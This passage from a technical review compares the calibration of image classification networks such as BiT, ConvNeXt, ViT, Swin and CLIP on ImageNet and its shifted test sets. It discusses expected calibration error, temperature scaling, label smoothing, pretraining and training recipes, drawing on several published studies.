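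The negative scores are hard to reconcile with the ECEs. ViT-L/16 has an ECE of only 3.1% on ImageNet-R, so its confidence is close to its accuracy at most confidence levels. Its more confident answers should therefore be right more often, unless it has almost the same confidence on every image. The ImageNet-R scores may contain an error, so they are weak evidence that well-calibrated networks are unreliable.

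### Larger networks under distribution shift

On ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, larger BiT networks are more accurate than smaller ones but worse calibrated. From BiT-R50x1 to BiT-R152x4, ECE rises from 8.5% to 15.8% on ImageNetV2 and from 24.9% to 31.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. ECE falls from 42.9% to 29.9% on ImageNet-A and shows no clear trend on ImageNet-R.

These opposite trends arise because average confidence and accuracy rise by different amounts. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence is the sum of its ECE and accuracy. By this estimate, from the smallest BiT to the largest, confidence on ImageNetV2 rises by about 12 points and accuracy by only 4. On ImageNet-Sketch, they rise by about 14 and 8 points. On ImageNet-A, confidence rises by only 7 points and accuracy by 20.

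BiT-R50x1 has very low accuracy on ImageNet-A because it is a 50-layer ResNet, like the classifiers used to filter that dataset. Larger networks therefore have much room to improve, so the fall in ECE on ImageNet-A is a poor guide to how model size affects ECE on other kinds of images.

ConvNeXt follows the same pattern, but with much lower ECE. From ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-XL, ECE rises on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch and falls slightly on ImageNet-A. Pinto and colleagues write that ECE typically decreases with size within a family, but in their results on clean images, it does so only for ConvNeXt and Swin. BiT's ECE rises from 3.5% to 9.4%, and ViT's from 1.4% to 1.8%.

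### The effect of image preprocessing

For their main results, Pinto and colleagues prepared the images the same way for every network, rescaling them to 256×256 pixels, cropping to the central 224×224 and normalising the colours. In an appendix, they repeated the tests with the timm library's recommended settings for each network. The results for ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin hardly changed, but BiT improved greatly.

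With the recommended preprocessing settings, the accuracy of BiT-R50x1 on clean images rose from 74% to 80%, and its ECE fell from 3.5% to 1.6%. On ImageNet-A, its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 26.9% and its ECE fell from 42.9% to 19.7%. (The appendix text gives the new ImageNet-A accuracy as 38.98%, but the appendix table lists that figure under ImageNet-R.) On ImageNetV2, its ECE fell from 8.5% to 1.8%, the lowest of any network in the study. The weights were the same in both tests, so preprocessing alone caused these changes.

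One likely reason is image size. Kolesnikov and colleagues, who developed BiT, fine-tuned it for ImageNet on images of at least 384×384 pixels, and networks often do worse on images at a different scale from those they were trained on. However, Pinto and colleagues describe their BiT checkpoints as fine-tuned at 224×224, and they didn't test which part of the preprocessing was responsible.

The new settings remove some but not all of BiT's disadvantage. On clean images, BiT-R152x2 now has 84.2% accuracy and an ECE of 3.0%. ViT-L/16, with almost the same accuracy, has an ECE of 1.7%, and Swin-B has an ECE of 8.5%. On ImageNet-A, BiT-R152x2 is both more accurate and better calibrated than ViT-L/16. On drawings and other renditions, however, the BiT networks are still much worse. Their ECE on ImageNet-Sketch is 18% to 25%, while every ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin network at 224 pixels stays below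 13%.

The comparison between ConvNeXt and ViT also depends on image size. Pinto and colleagues tested versions of both fine-tuned at 384×384 pixels. ViT-L/16's ECE on ImageNet-A fell from 12.6% to 6.1%, lower than that of any ConvNeXt, as its accuracy rose from 46% to 63%. Its lead on clean images shrank slightly. ConvNeXt's advantage on ImageNet-A at the lower resolution is therefore not a stable difference between the two designs.

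### Pretraining and calibration under shift

The BiT experiments of 2021 measured the effect of pretraining volume only on clean images. Pinto and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence on shifted images, because they also tested three networks trained on ImageNet alone. The table gives the ECEs (in percent), with and without pretraining, for two of these networks, a convolutional network and a transformer of almost the same size.

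| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 22.8 | 22.6 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K | 8.5 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Swin-B | none | 5.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 20.4 |

Without pretraining, ConvNeXt-B's ECE is 0.5 points higher on clean images and two to three times as high on the shifted sets. Swin-B without pretraining is better calibrated on clean images but much worse on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A.

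Some of the increase in ECE comes from lower accuracy, since ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is 38% without pretraining and 49% with it. Accuracy can't explain all of the increase, though, because the pretrained ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of only 18% on ImageNet-Sketch but an ECE of 13%, compared with 22.8% for ConvNeXt-B without pretraining.

Without pretraining, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the transformer Swin-B have similar ECEs on all four shifted sets, and their ECEs on ImageNet-Sketch are the same to one decimal place. Pretraining lowers the ECE on ImageNet-Sketch by about 14 points for ConvNeXt-B and 15 for Swin-B. Pinto and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about architecture from this one pair because they found few checkpoints without pretraining.

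### Comparing networks as released

Pinto and colleagues deliberately left each family's training recipe unchanged. An earlier study had tried to equalise recipes by training a small transformer for 100 epochs instead of 300 and removing some of its augmentation and regularisation, which lowered its accuracy. That comparison was fair only in a narrow sense. Testing the released checkpoints is more useful to someone choosing a network, who wants to know how the best available version of each family performs.

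Differences between families can't be attributed to architecture in this comparison. Swin-B and ViT-L/16 differ in attention, patch size and training recipe, and any of these could account for the 6.6-point gap in ECE on clean images. The same applies to BiT and ConvNeXt. Pinto and colleagues suggest that design elements from transformers, such as layer normalisation, may have closed the gap between convolutional networks and transformers, but they call this speculation and say that too many variables are involved.

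A single well-calibrated convolutional family is a counterexample to the claim that convolution makes a network poorly calibrated, whatever the reason for the family's good calibration. Finding that reason would require training the same architecture with several recipes.

### ConvNeXt and ViT at equal accuracy

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compares more closely matched networks, ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-B/16. DeiT3-B/16 has the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but an improved training recipe. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and classify 85.5% of the clean images correctly. ConvNeXt-B has 89 million parameters and DeiT3-B/16 has 87 million. An appendix adds other sizes. The table gives the ECEs in percent, computed with 15 bins.

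| Test set | Network | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet | ViT (DeiT3) | – | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet-R | ConvNeXt | 7.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet-R | ViT (DeiT3) | – | 5.6 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

ConvNeXt has the lower ECE at every size and on both test sets, by 1.0 to 2.1 percentage points. The two networks have nearly equal accuracy at each size from Base upwards, so sampling bias can't easily explain the gap on clean images. Larger ConvNeXts are slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on ImageNet-R, similar to what Minderer and colleagues found on clean and heavily corrupted images.

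Vishniakov and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2021 survey to its older convolutional networks, but changes in how transformers are trained also contribute. In the tests by Pinto and colleagues, ViT-B/16 had an ECE of 1.4% and an accuracy of 78.0% on clean images. DeiT3-B/16 has the same architecture, but its ECE is 4.3% and its accuracy is 85.5%. ConvNeXt-B has nearly the same ECE in both studies (2.9% and 2.5%), so differences in measurement are unlikely to explain the gap between the two transformers.

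ConvNeXt is therefore better calibrated than the transformer on clean images in one study and worse in the other mainly because the studies use different transformers. Changing the training recipe while keeping the architecture fixed tripled ECE, a larger difference than the gap between ConvNeXt and either transformer. The recipe can affect calibration at least as much as the choice between convolution and attention.

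These ECEs were also measured without temperature scaling, and in the 2021 survey ViT and BiT differed in calibration on clean images only after scaling. Vishniakov and colleagues describe their supervised networks as slightly underconfident, which a single temperature could partly correct. A fair test of the 2021 result would repeat the comparison with scaling, especially since *Beyond Overconfidence* reports that ConvNeXt has a higher ECE than ViT on clean images but the lowest ECE under shift.

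### ConvNeXt and ViT trained on images with text

Vishniakov and colleagues also compared base-sized ConvNeXt and ViT networks trained with CLIP's method of matching images to text. Both networks came from OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP, and were trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image–text pairs. ViT was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 7.3% on ImageNet and 13.3% on ImageNet-R, compared with 8.5% and 14.1% for ConvNeXt.

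At larger sizes the order reverses. The Large ConvNeXt has an ECE of 1.7% on ImageNet, compared with 3.0% for the Large ViT, and it also has the lower ECE on ImageNet-R. But the larger networks were pretrained on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many image-text pairs as the base networks' pretraining data, so size and data changed together. ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet fell from 8.5% to 1.7% between the base and large versions, a much larger difference than the one between ConvNeXt and ViT at either size.

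In the base-sized networks, training method matters more for calibration than architecture does. On ImageNet-R, the CLIP networks are more accurate, but their ECE is 13% to 14%, compared with 3% to 4% for the supervised networks. Vishniakov and colleagues infer that training data and objective could influence calibration more than architecture does. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of data and objective, and only the supervised networks had been fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes.

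The 2021 survey by Minderer and colleagues had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. Vishniakov and colleagues think their results differ because the survey used OpenAI's original checkpoints. If so, training on different collections of images and text can produce very different calibration in networks with the same architecture and type of training.

### A comparison of 326 networks

Robin Hesse and colleagues (2025) compared many more designs in *Beyond Accuracy*, a different paper from the satellite-image study with the same main title. They measured nine properties of 326 released networks, including calibration on clean ImageNet. Their calibration error is the geometric mean of ECE and a per-class error. The per-class error is tiny because most of the 1,000 class probabilities are close to zero, so the combined values can't be compared with the ECEs above.

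The researchers matched 46 convolutional networks from 2020 or later with 46 transformers of nearly the same size. Average accuracy was 81% in both groups. Calibration error was 0.0048 for the convolutional networks and 0.0046 for the transformers, which was not a statistically significant difference. The paper's summary says that transformers do better on almost all the properties, but their lead in calibration is negligible.

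Some convolutional networks appear several times among the 46, so the comparison has fewer independent observations than its size suggests. The transformer group also includes hybrids such as ConViT, whose attention layers have a built-in tendency to behave like convolutions, so the two groups partly overlap. Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they could control fewer variables here than in their other comparisons.

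Pretraining made a much larger difference. Convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a calibration error of 0.0026, compared with 0.0048 for similar networks trained on ImageNet alone. For transformers, the figures were 0.0027 and 0.0046. In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, BiT's ECE on clean images barely depended on the pretraining dataset. The 2021 figures were temperature-scaled, which may have hidden an effect on average confidence. Some of the 2025 pairs also differ in more than their training data. For example, the ordinary ResNet-50 is paired with BiT-R50x1.

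Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect of the training recipe with the architecture fixed. They compared five standard ResNets, from 18 to 152 layers, with versions trained by two newer recipes that use longer training, more augmentation and a different loss. Average ECE more than doubled, from 4.0% for the standard versions to 8.5% and 10.3% for the newer ones. In a wider set of 19 architectures, the same two recipes lowered the combined calibration error instead, so the direction of the effect depends on the networks or the measure.

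Among newer networks, calibration varies as much within an architecture type as between types. Two transformers, Hiera-B and a DINOv2 model with only its final layer trained on ImageNet, have about 85% accuracy, but their calibration errors are 0.0130 and 0.0011. ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional successor to ConvNeXt, has 87% accuracy and an error of 0.0023. EVA02-B/14, another transformer, has 88% accuracy and an error of 0.0039. All four had self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels.

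The 2021 claim about MLP-Mixers has had less scrutiny. Neither Pinto and colleagues nor Vishniakov and colleagues included one. Their results show that a convolutional network can match a transformer, but not whether an MLP-Mixer keeps the advantage it had over BiT.

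## A survey of 523 ImageNet models and their training methods

ViT-B/16 and DeiT3-B/16 have the same architecture but differ threefold in ECE, though they are only one pair. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares 523 released ImageNet classifiers from the open-source libraries timm and torchvision. Some vision transformers outperformed every other model, while those trained with other recipes did not stand out.

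All these measurements use ordinary ImageNet validation images. They test whether transformers are better calibrated than other families, but not whether any advantage holds on corrupted or unfamiliar images. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), a companion paper by the same researchers, studies a different kind of shift, in which the images show classes absent from training.

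### Calibration and useful confidence

Galil and colleagues measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins, as Guo and colleagues did, and added two measures of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

One metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness. The 523 models' scores range from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85.

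The other measure is coverage at a fixed accuracy. The user sets a target accuracy, such as 99%, and the model abstains on its least confident predictions until the rest meet the target. Coverage is the largest share of images the model can still answer.

Galil and colleagues use two imaginary models to show that a low ECE and a useful confidence can come apart. Both predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Their calibration errors are

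$$\text{ECE}_A = |0.95 - 0.95| = 0, \qquad \text{ECE}_B = 0.4 \times |1 - 0.6| + 0.6 \times |0 - 0.4| = 0.40.$$

Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is very badly calibrated. A also has a better negative log-likelihood and Brier score, largely because it is more accurate. But an investor who trades only when B's confidence is 0.6 never loses money, and can still trade on 40% of the shares. With A, every trade has a 5% risk, because its confidence is the same for good and bad predictions. B has an AUROC of 1 and A has 0.5. At a required accuracy of 99%, B covers 40% of the shares and A covers none.

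The investor needs past results to learn that a confidence of 0.6 from model B means the prediction is certain to be right. Anyone who took the number at face value would expect to lose four trades in ten. ECE measures this gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and the gap matters most when the user can't abstain. Galil and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast, which has to come out every day, so its stated probabilities must be right.

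In less extreme cases too, a classifier with a lower ECE can have a lower AUROC. *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement* gives an example of one hypothetical classifier with an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.774, and another with an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.995.

Among the real models, EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, has the lowest AUROC. It is more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer trained without pretraining. Yet its accuracy stays below 95% at every coverage, even when it answers only the images it is most confident about. ViT-B/32-SAM stays above 95% whenever it answers fewer than half the images. A hospital that can refer half its scans to a doctor would be better off with ViT-B/32-SAM.

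### Two groups of vision transformers

The best vision transformer is 99% accurate on the 47% of images where it is most confident, and 95% accurate on the most confident 80%. No other type of network reaches 99% accuracy on more than 30% of the images. A ViT-L/16 with 384-pixel input has the highest AUROC, 0.885, and is also the fourth most accurate of the 523 models. Small vision transformers also do well, and the best calibrated of them, ViT-T/16, has an ECE of 0.0054. With 15 bins and 50,000 images, sampling bias alone could produce an ECE of up to about 0.007, so this network is indistinguishable from a perfectly calibrated one.

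These results hold only for vision transformers trained with certain recipes, including the original one by Dosovitskiy and colleagues. Galil and colleagues label the rest "ViT*" in their plots. These include DeiT, DeiT3, torchvision's vision transformers and some models trained on weakly labelled images. The ViT* models don't show the same lead, even when trained with a similar amount of data and strong augmentation (random changes to the training images).

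The difference in calibration between ViT and ViT* networks is hard to reconcile with the claim that architecture determines calibration, because the two groups have essentially the same layers. Attention may still allow good calibration that only some training recipes achieve. Testing this would require training convolutional networks with the successful recipes, which a survey of released models can't do.

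Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) called ViT "by far the most superior architecture" for estimating uncertainty in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, an earlier version of the survey that covered 484 models. In the 2023 version, they restrict the claim to a subset of ViTs and ask whether the architecture explains their advantage at all.

The split also fits the conflicting results for ConvNeXt, which was better calibrated on clean images than DeiT3, a model from the weaker group here, but slightly worse than the ViTs that Pinto and colleagues tested. The survey's table of model families doesn't include ConvNeXt, so the survey doesn't show whether ConvNeXt matches the best ViTs. The table also omits MLP-Mixer, but it includes ResMLP, a related perceptron network.

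The best ViTs also have a less clear lead in ECE once every model has its own temperature. Galil and colleagues fitted each temperature on 5,000 validation images and tested on the other 45,000. The order of the families stayed much the same, and the worst models closed most of their gap to the middle. But the fastest versions of HardCoRe-NAS, a family of small convolutional networks, became the best calibrated of all. This is a direct exception to the pattern found by Minderer and colleagues, in which ViT pulled ahead of convolutional networks on clean images only after temperature scaling, though it concerns only calibration and not accuracy.

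Temperature scaling improved AUROC for most models. It never changes the predicted class, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. For example, an image with logits (2, 0, 0) and another with logits (2, 0.8, −10) have confidences of 0.79 and 0.77 at $T = 1$, but 0.58 and 0.64 at $T = 2$, so the order reverses. In the survey, AUROC mostly improved for models whose fitted temperature was below 1 and tended to fall for the others. A few models had a higher ECE after scaling, because fitting minimises the negative log-likelihood rather than ECE.

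### Plex and CLIP

Plex L, the largest version of Plex, has an AUROC of 0.877. Eighteen ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K have higher AUROCs, even though Plex's developers designed it to estimate uncertainty well and pretrained it on 4 billion images. Two of these ViTs have only 22 million and 36 million parameters.

The comparison of calibration is rougher because Plex's ECE, slightly below 0.01, is an average over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Six ViTs in the survey reach that level, but on ImageNet alone. Plex's main advantage may be on corrupted images, which Galil and colleagues did not test. On ImageNet-C, Plex-L/32 had less than half the ECE of an ordinary ViT-L/32.

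The best-calibrated version of CLIP had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than 96% of the models in the survey. Unlike the zero-shot CLIP in the 2021 survey, it uses a ViT-B/32 with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's features with ImageNet labels. The zero-shot versions were also well calibrated for their size, though not as well as the best ViTs. Adding a probe made every CLIP network much more accurate but worsened the calibration of some.

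### Searching the recipes for a cause

In an appendix, Galil and colleagues compare the training settings of seven ViT recipes, three successful and four not, to look for what the successful ones share. The table gives some of these settings. CutMix, a relative of MixUp, pastes part of one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area. Dropout here means switching off random parts of the network during training only. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is an optimiser designed to find weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss.

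| Recipe | Pretraining | Batch size | Dropout | MixUp | CutMix | Among the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ViT | ImageNet-21K | 4,096 | yes | no | no | yes |
| ViT, adapted augmentation | ImageNet-21K | 4,096 | yes | adapted | no | yes |
| ViT with SAM | none | 4,096 | yes | no | no | yes |
| DeiT | none | 1,024 | no | yes | yes | no |
| DeiT3 | none | 2,048 | no | yes | yes | no |
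| DeiT3, pretrained | ImageNet-21K | 2,048 | no | no | yes | no |
| torchvision | none | 512 | no | yes | yes | no |

Galil and colleagues consider several explanations for why some training recipes succeed and others don't. They argue that pretraining isn't the cause, because the SAM networks rank their predictions very well without it, while the pretrained DeiT3 networks fall short. The optimiser doesn't explain the difference either, since two successful recipes and torchvision's unsuccessful one all use AdamW, a version of Adam. Advanced augmentation isn't necessary for success, because the original recipe and the SAM recipe did without it. The remaining candidate is batch size, the number of images per training step, which is 4,096 in every successful recipe. The researchers doubt that doubling it from 2,048 could make so large a difference, and conclude that the cause "remains elusive".

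Their table shows other differences besides batch size that could explain the results. All three successful recipes use dropout and not CutMix, while all four unsuccessful ones use CutMix and not dropout. The successful recipes also have a shorter warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises. The argument about augmentation shows only that a ViT can succeed without it. Augmentation could still do harm, and CutMix is a plausible cause because it trains a network on labels split between classes, which directly affects its confidence. This would fit Hesse and colleagues' finding that recipes with more augmentation and other changes more than doubled the average ECE of five standard ResNets.

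The table can't establish any of this. It has seven recipes and more than twenty settings, so a few settings would probably separate the groups by chance. Some of the recipes also come from overlapping research teams, which tend to reuse their settings. Retraining one ViT with and without CutMix, changing nothing else, would be more informative than adding another column.

The evidence that ViTs do not need pretraining is weaker for calibration than for ranking. It comes mainly from the SAM networks. In 2022, Galil and colleagues described these networks' ECE as average compared with other models, and suggested that pretraining or augmentation might explain the excellent calibration of other ViTs. The 2023 appendix mentions only the SAM networks' AUROC. These networks therefore show that a ViT can rank its answers well without pretraining, but leave open whether it can be equally well calibrated.

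### Changing one training method at a time

The survey's best evidence about training comes from matched pairs of models that have the same architecture and training recipe except for the method being tested. Galil and colleagues used these pairs to test distillation, pretraining on ImageNet-21K, adversarial training (which includes images altered to mislead the network) and several kinds of weakly or semi-supervised learning.

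In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network, usually alongside the true labels. Distillation lowered ECE and raised AUROC more than any other training method in the comparison. It helped even when the teacher was much worse than the student on both measures, so students don't simply copy good calibration from their teachers.

The teacher can be an earlier version of the student. In one group of models, the developers removed parts of a trained network and used the original to teach the reduced one. The reduced networks did better than their teachers, though usually on only one of the two measures. Using a different network as the teacher tended to improve both. Networks reduced in a similar way without distillation did not improve, which suggests that distillation, rather than the smaller size, caused the improvement.

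Galil and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility, which the survey doesn't test, is that the teacher's probabilities carry information that a plain label lacks. If the teacher gives an unclear picture 60% otter and 30% beaver, the student learns to be less than fully confident about that image, whereas plain labels train it towards a confidence of 1 on every image.

Pretraining alone helped much less. Across the pairs, it improved ECE slightly but lowered AUROC. One recipe that combined ImageNet-21K pretraining with distillation gave large improvements, and the comparison with ordinary pretraining suggests that most of the gain came from distillation.

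Few developers release two models that differ in only one respect, so the samples are uneven. For ViTs, the pretraining comparison uses eight pairs of DeiT3 networks, in which pretraining improved ECE by 0.01 and AUROC by 0.16 (on a scale of 0 to 100). Galil and colleagues call both gains slight. If the ECE figure is a fraction, as elsewhere in their paper, the gain is a full percentage point, which is more than the difference between the smallest and largest ViT in the 2021 survey. They had warned in their 2022 version that their sample was too small for firm conclusions about pretraining. Hesse and colleagues later measured a large benefit from pretraining on the same collection.

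### Size trends with opposite signs

Across all 523 models, ECE has almost no correlation with the number of parameters or with accuracy. Galil and colleagues contrast this with the 2017 finding that larger networks are worse calibrated. Within many families, size and calibration are strongly related, but the direction varies between families. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the models and run from −1 to 1. A positive number means larger models in the family do better.

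| Family | Type | Models | Size and calibration | Size and AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XCiT | transformer | 28 | 0.94 | −0.79 |
| NFNet | convolutional | 13 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ResNeXt, weakly supervised | convolutional | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| ViT* | transformer | 26 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| ResNet | convolutional | 33 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EfficientNet | convolutional | 50 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| ViT | transformer | 31 | −0.67 | 0.50 |
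| BiT | convolutional | 8 | −0.85 | −0.20 |
| DLA | convolutional | 10 | −0.90 | 0.77 |
| RegNetX | convolutional | 12 | −0.96 | 0.20 |

Both ends of the table include convolutional networks, so convolution doesn't determine the direction of the trend. BiT, ViT and the weakly supervised ResNeXt networks follow the trends that Minderer and colleagues reported for them on clean images. The ResNeXt result adds little evidence because these are most likely the same four networks they tested, and a correlation of 0.80 or more among four models would occur by chance one time in six.

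The correlations are weak in the two largest families, EfficientNet and ResNet, possibly because each includes models trained with many different recipes. In DLA, larger networks are worse calibrated but rank their answers better, and in XCiT the reverse is true. Choosing a size within either family therefore requires deciding whether calibration or ranking matters more.

Larger ViTs are worse calibrated in the successful group and better calibrated in the other, although both groups have the same architecture. For XCiT, the correlation between size and calibration was 0.94 without distillation and 0.02 with it. The relationship between size and calibration therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

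## Underconfident models whose calibration improves under shift

ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. As distribution shift makes images harder to classify, an overconfident network usually becomes worse calibrated, but an underconfident one can become better calibrated even though it makes more mistakes. Several of the newer ImageNet networks improve in this way, so a falling ECE could mean either that they handle shift well or that they were underconfident to begin with and shift happened to offset that error.

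### How calibration can improve while accuracy falls

Corruption usually lowers accuracy faster than confidence. If a network is already overconfident on clean images, this widens the gap between the two at every severity. An underconfident network starts with accuracy above confidence, so the gap first narrows, and at some severity the two are equal and the network looks well calibrated. At higher severities, its accuracy drops below its confidence and it becomes overconfident.

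The table gives a hypothetical example with invented numbers. On clean images (severity 0), network O is overconfident by 0.02 and network U is underconfident by 0.10. The two networks have the same accuracy at every severity, and O's confidence is always 0.12 higher than U's. For simplicity, each network's gap between confidence and accuracy at a given severity is the same in every bin, so its ECE is the size of that gap.

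| Severity | Accuracy of both | Confidence of O | ECE of O | Confidence of U | ECE of U | ECE of either after recalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
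| 5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

U has the lower ECE from severity 2 upwards and reaches zero at severity 3. But corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence by the same amount in both networks. U does better only because its confidence starts far enough below its accuracy to offset a medium amount of corruption.

The last column shows the results of recalibrating both networks on clean images, which lowers O's confidence by 0.02 and raises U's by 0.10 everywhere. The two networks then have identical ECEs at every severity. Temperature scaling is less uniform, because it changes middling confidences more than those close to 1, but it has much the same effect on average confidence.

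Recalibration helps U on clean images and at severity 1, and harms it from severity 2 onwards. To see when this happens in general, let $u$ be the underconfidence on clean images and $d$ the amount by which corruption has since raised confidence relative to accuracy. The ECE is $|d-u|$ without recalibration and $d$ with it, so recalibration does harm once

$$d > |d-u|, \quad\text{that is, once}\quad d > \frac{u}{2}.$$

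In the example $u$ is 0.10, and $d$ passes 0.05 between severities 1 and 2.

### Average confidence as a confounder

In an appendix to the 2021 survey, Minderer and colleagues argue that average over- or underconfidence hides the differences they wanted to compare between model families. They measured it by finding the temperature that would give each network the best confidence on each test set. A temperature above 1 means that the network was overconfident on those images, and one below 1 that it was underconfident. (The appendix describes the temperature as a number that multiplies the logits, but values above 1 indicate overconfidence only if it divides them.)

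The best temperature for an ideal network would be 1 on every test set. Finding the best temperature for blurred images requires labels for those images, so this measure is useful for diagnosing a network but not for correcting one in use.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, used a simpler measure, the signed ECE, which keeps the sign of each bin's gap:

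$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

Without the absolute value, expected calibration error is the overall accuracy minus the average confidence, so the choice of bins has no effect. A positive value means underconfidence. On the ImageNet validation images, Kim and colleagues found negative values for two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, and positive values for two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

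The clearest case of underconfidence in the 2021 survey is EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a convolutional family of four models with 7.9 million to 66.7 million parameters. These models tend to need a temperature below 1 on clean images. Before temperature scaling, their ECE is lower at high corruption severities than at low ones. After scaling, it rises with severity, as it does for every other family. Minderer and colleagues conclude that these models are not better calibrated in general, because their underconfidence improves calibration on heavily corrupted images but worsens it on clean or mildly corrupted ones.

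The survey's main finding about corruption survives this objection, because ViT and MLP-Mixer kept their advantage after temperature scaling.

### Label smoothing

Minderer and colleagues suggest that label smoothing may explain why the NoisyStudent models are underconfident. An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of that probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, so the correct class has a target of $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ and every other class has a target of $\varepsilon/K$.

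With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the targets are 0.9001 for the labeled class and 0.0001 for each of the others. A network that reproduced them exactly would match the label on every training image, but with a confidence of only 0.90. Smoothing can reduce overfitting and improve accuracy, and earlier researchers had reported that it also improves calibration.

To test that claim, Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4, a mid-sized convolutional network, on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing and measured each version's calibration on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on the corruption severity. After they scaled each network with a temperature fitted on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. The best-fitting temperatures showed that smoothing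 had lowered confidence. ResNets behaved similarly.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released models because only the amount of smoothing varied. It shows that changing the training labels is enough to make a network look better calibrated under shift. Minderer and colleagues advise training without smoothing and then applying temperature scaling.

They describe smoothing as a bias in confidence much like temperature scaling, except that it isn't tuned to the data. If that were its only effect, all the networks should have had about the same ECE after temperature scaling. The unsmoothed network had the lowest ECE, so smoothing must also have made a change that a single temperature couldn't undo.

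Label smoothing is a less certain explanation for NoisyStudent's underconfidence. NoisyStudent is the only family in the survey trained with label smoothing, but it also differs from the others in its use of unlabelled images. The survey includes no NoisyStudent model retrained without smoothing to test whether the underconfidence disappears.

MixUp and CutMix also soften the training labels. *OA-CutMix* (2026) compares them on ResNet and DeiT networks trained from scratch on three small image datasets. CutMix gave the ResNets a lower average ECE than MixUp (9.1% versus 12.2%), but MixUp gave the DeiTs a lower one (6.0% versus 8.8%). A corrected CutMix, whose labels match the content of the combined image more closely, reduced the DeiTs' ECE to 3.3%.

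The choice of labels can change a transformer's ECE by more than five percentage points with the architecture fixed. ECE has no sign, so these figures don't show whether the mixing methods caused overconfidence or underconfidence.

### Six ImageNet networks

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner tested whether the 2021 survey's results hold for newer networks. They used six checkpoints from the timm library, three of which they call current-generation and three traditional. (The listing of *Beyond Overconfidence* has a different subtitle from the paper itself and calls the newer networks foundation models.)

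| Network | Main operation | Training before ImageNet | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | convolution | none | traditional |
| Swin-S3-B | attention in windows | none | traditional |
| ViT-B/16 | attention | ImageNet-21K | traditional |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolution | ImageNet-21K | current |
| BEiT-B/16 | attention | ImageNet-21K, first by filling in hidden patches | current |
| EVA-S/14 | attention | ImageNet-21K, by filling in hidden patches | current |

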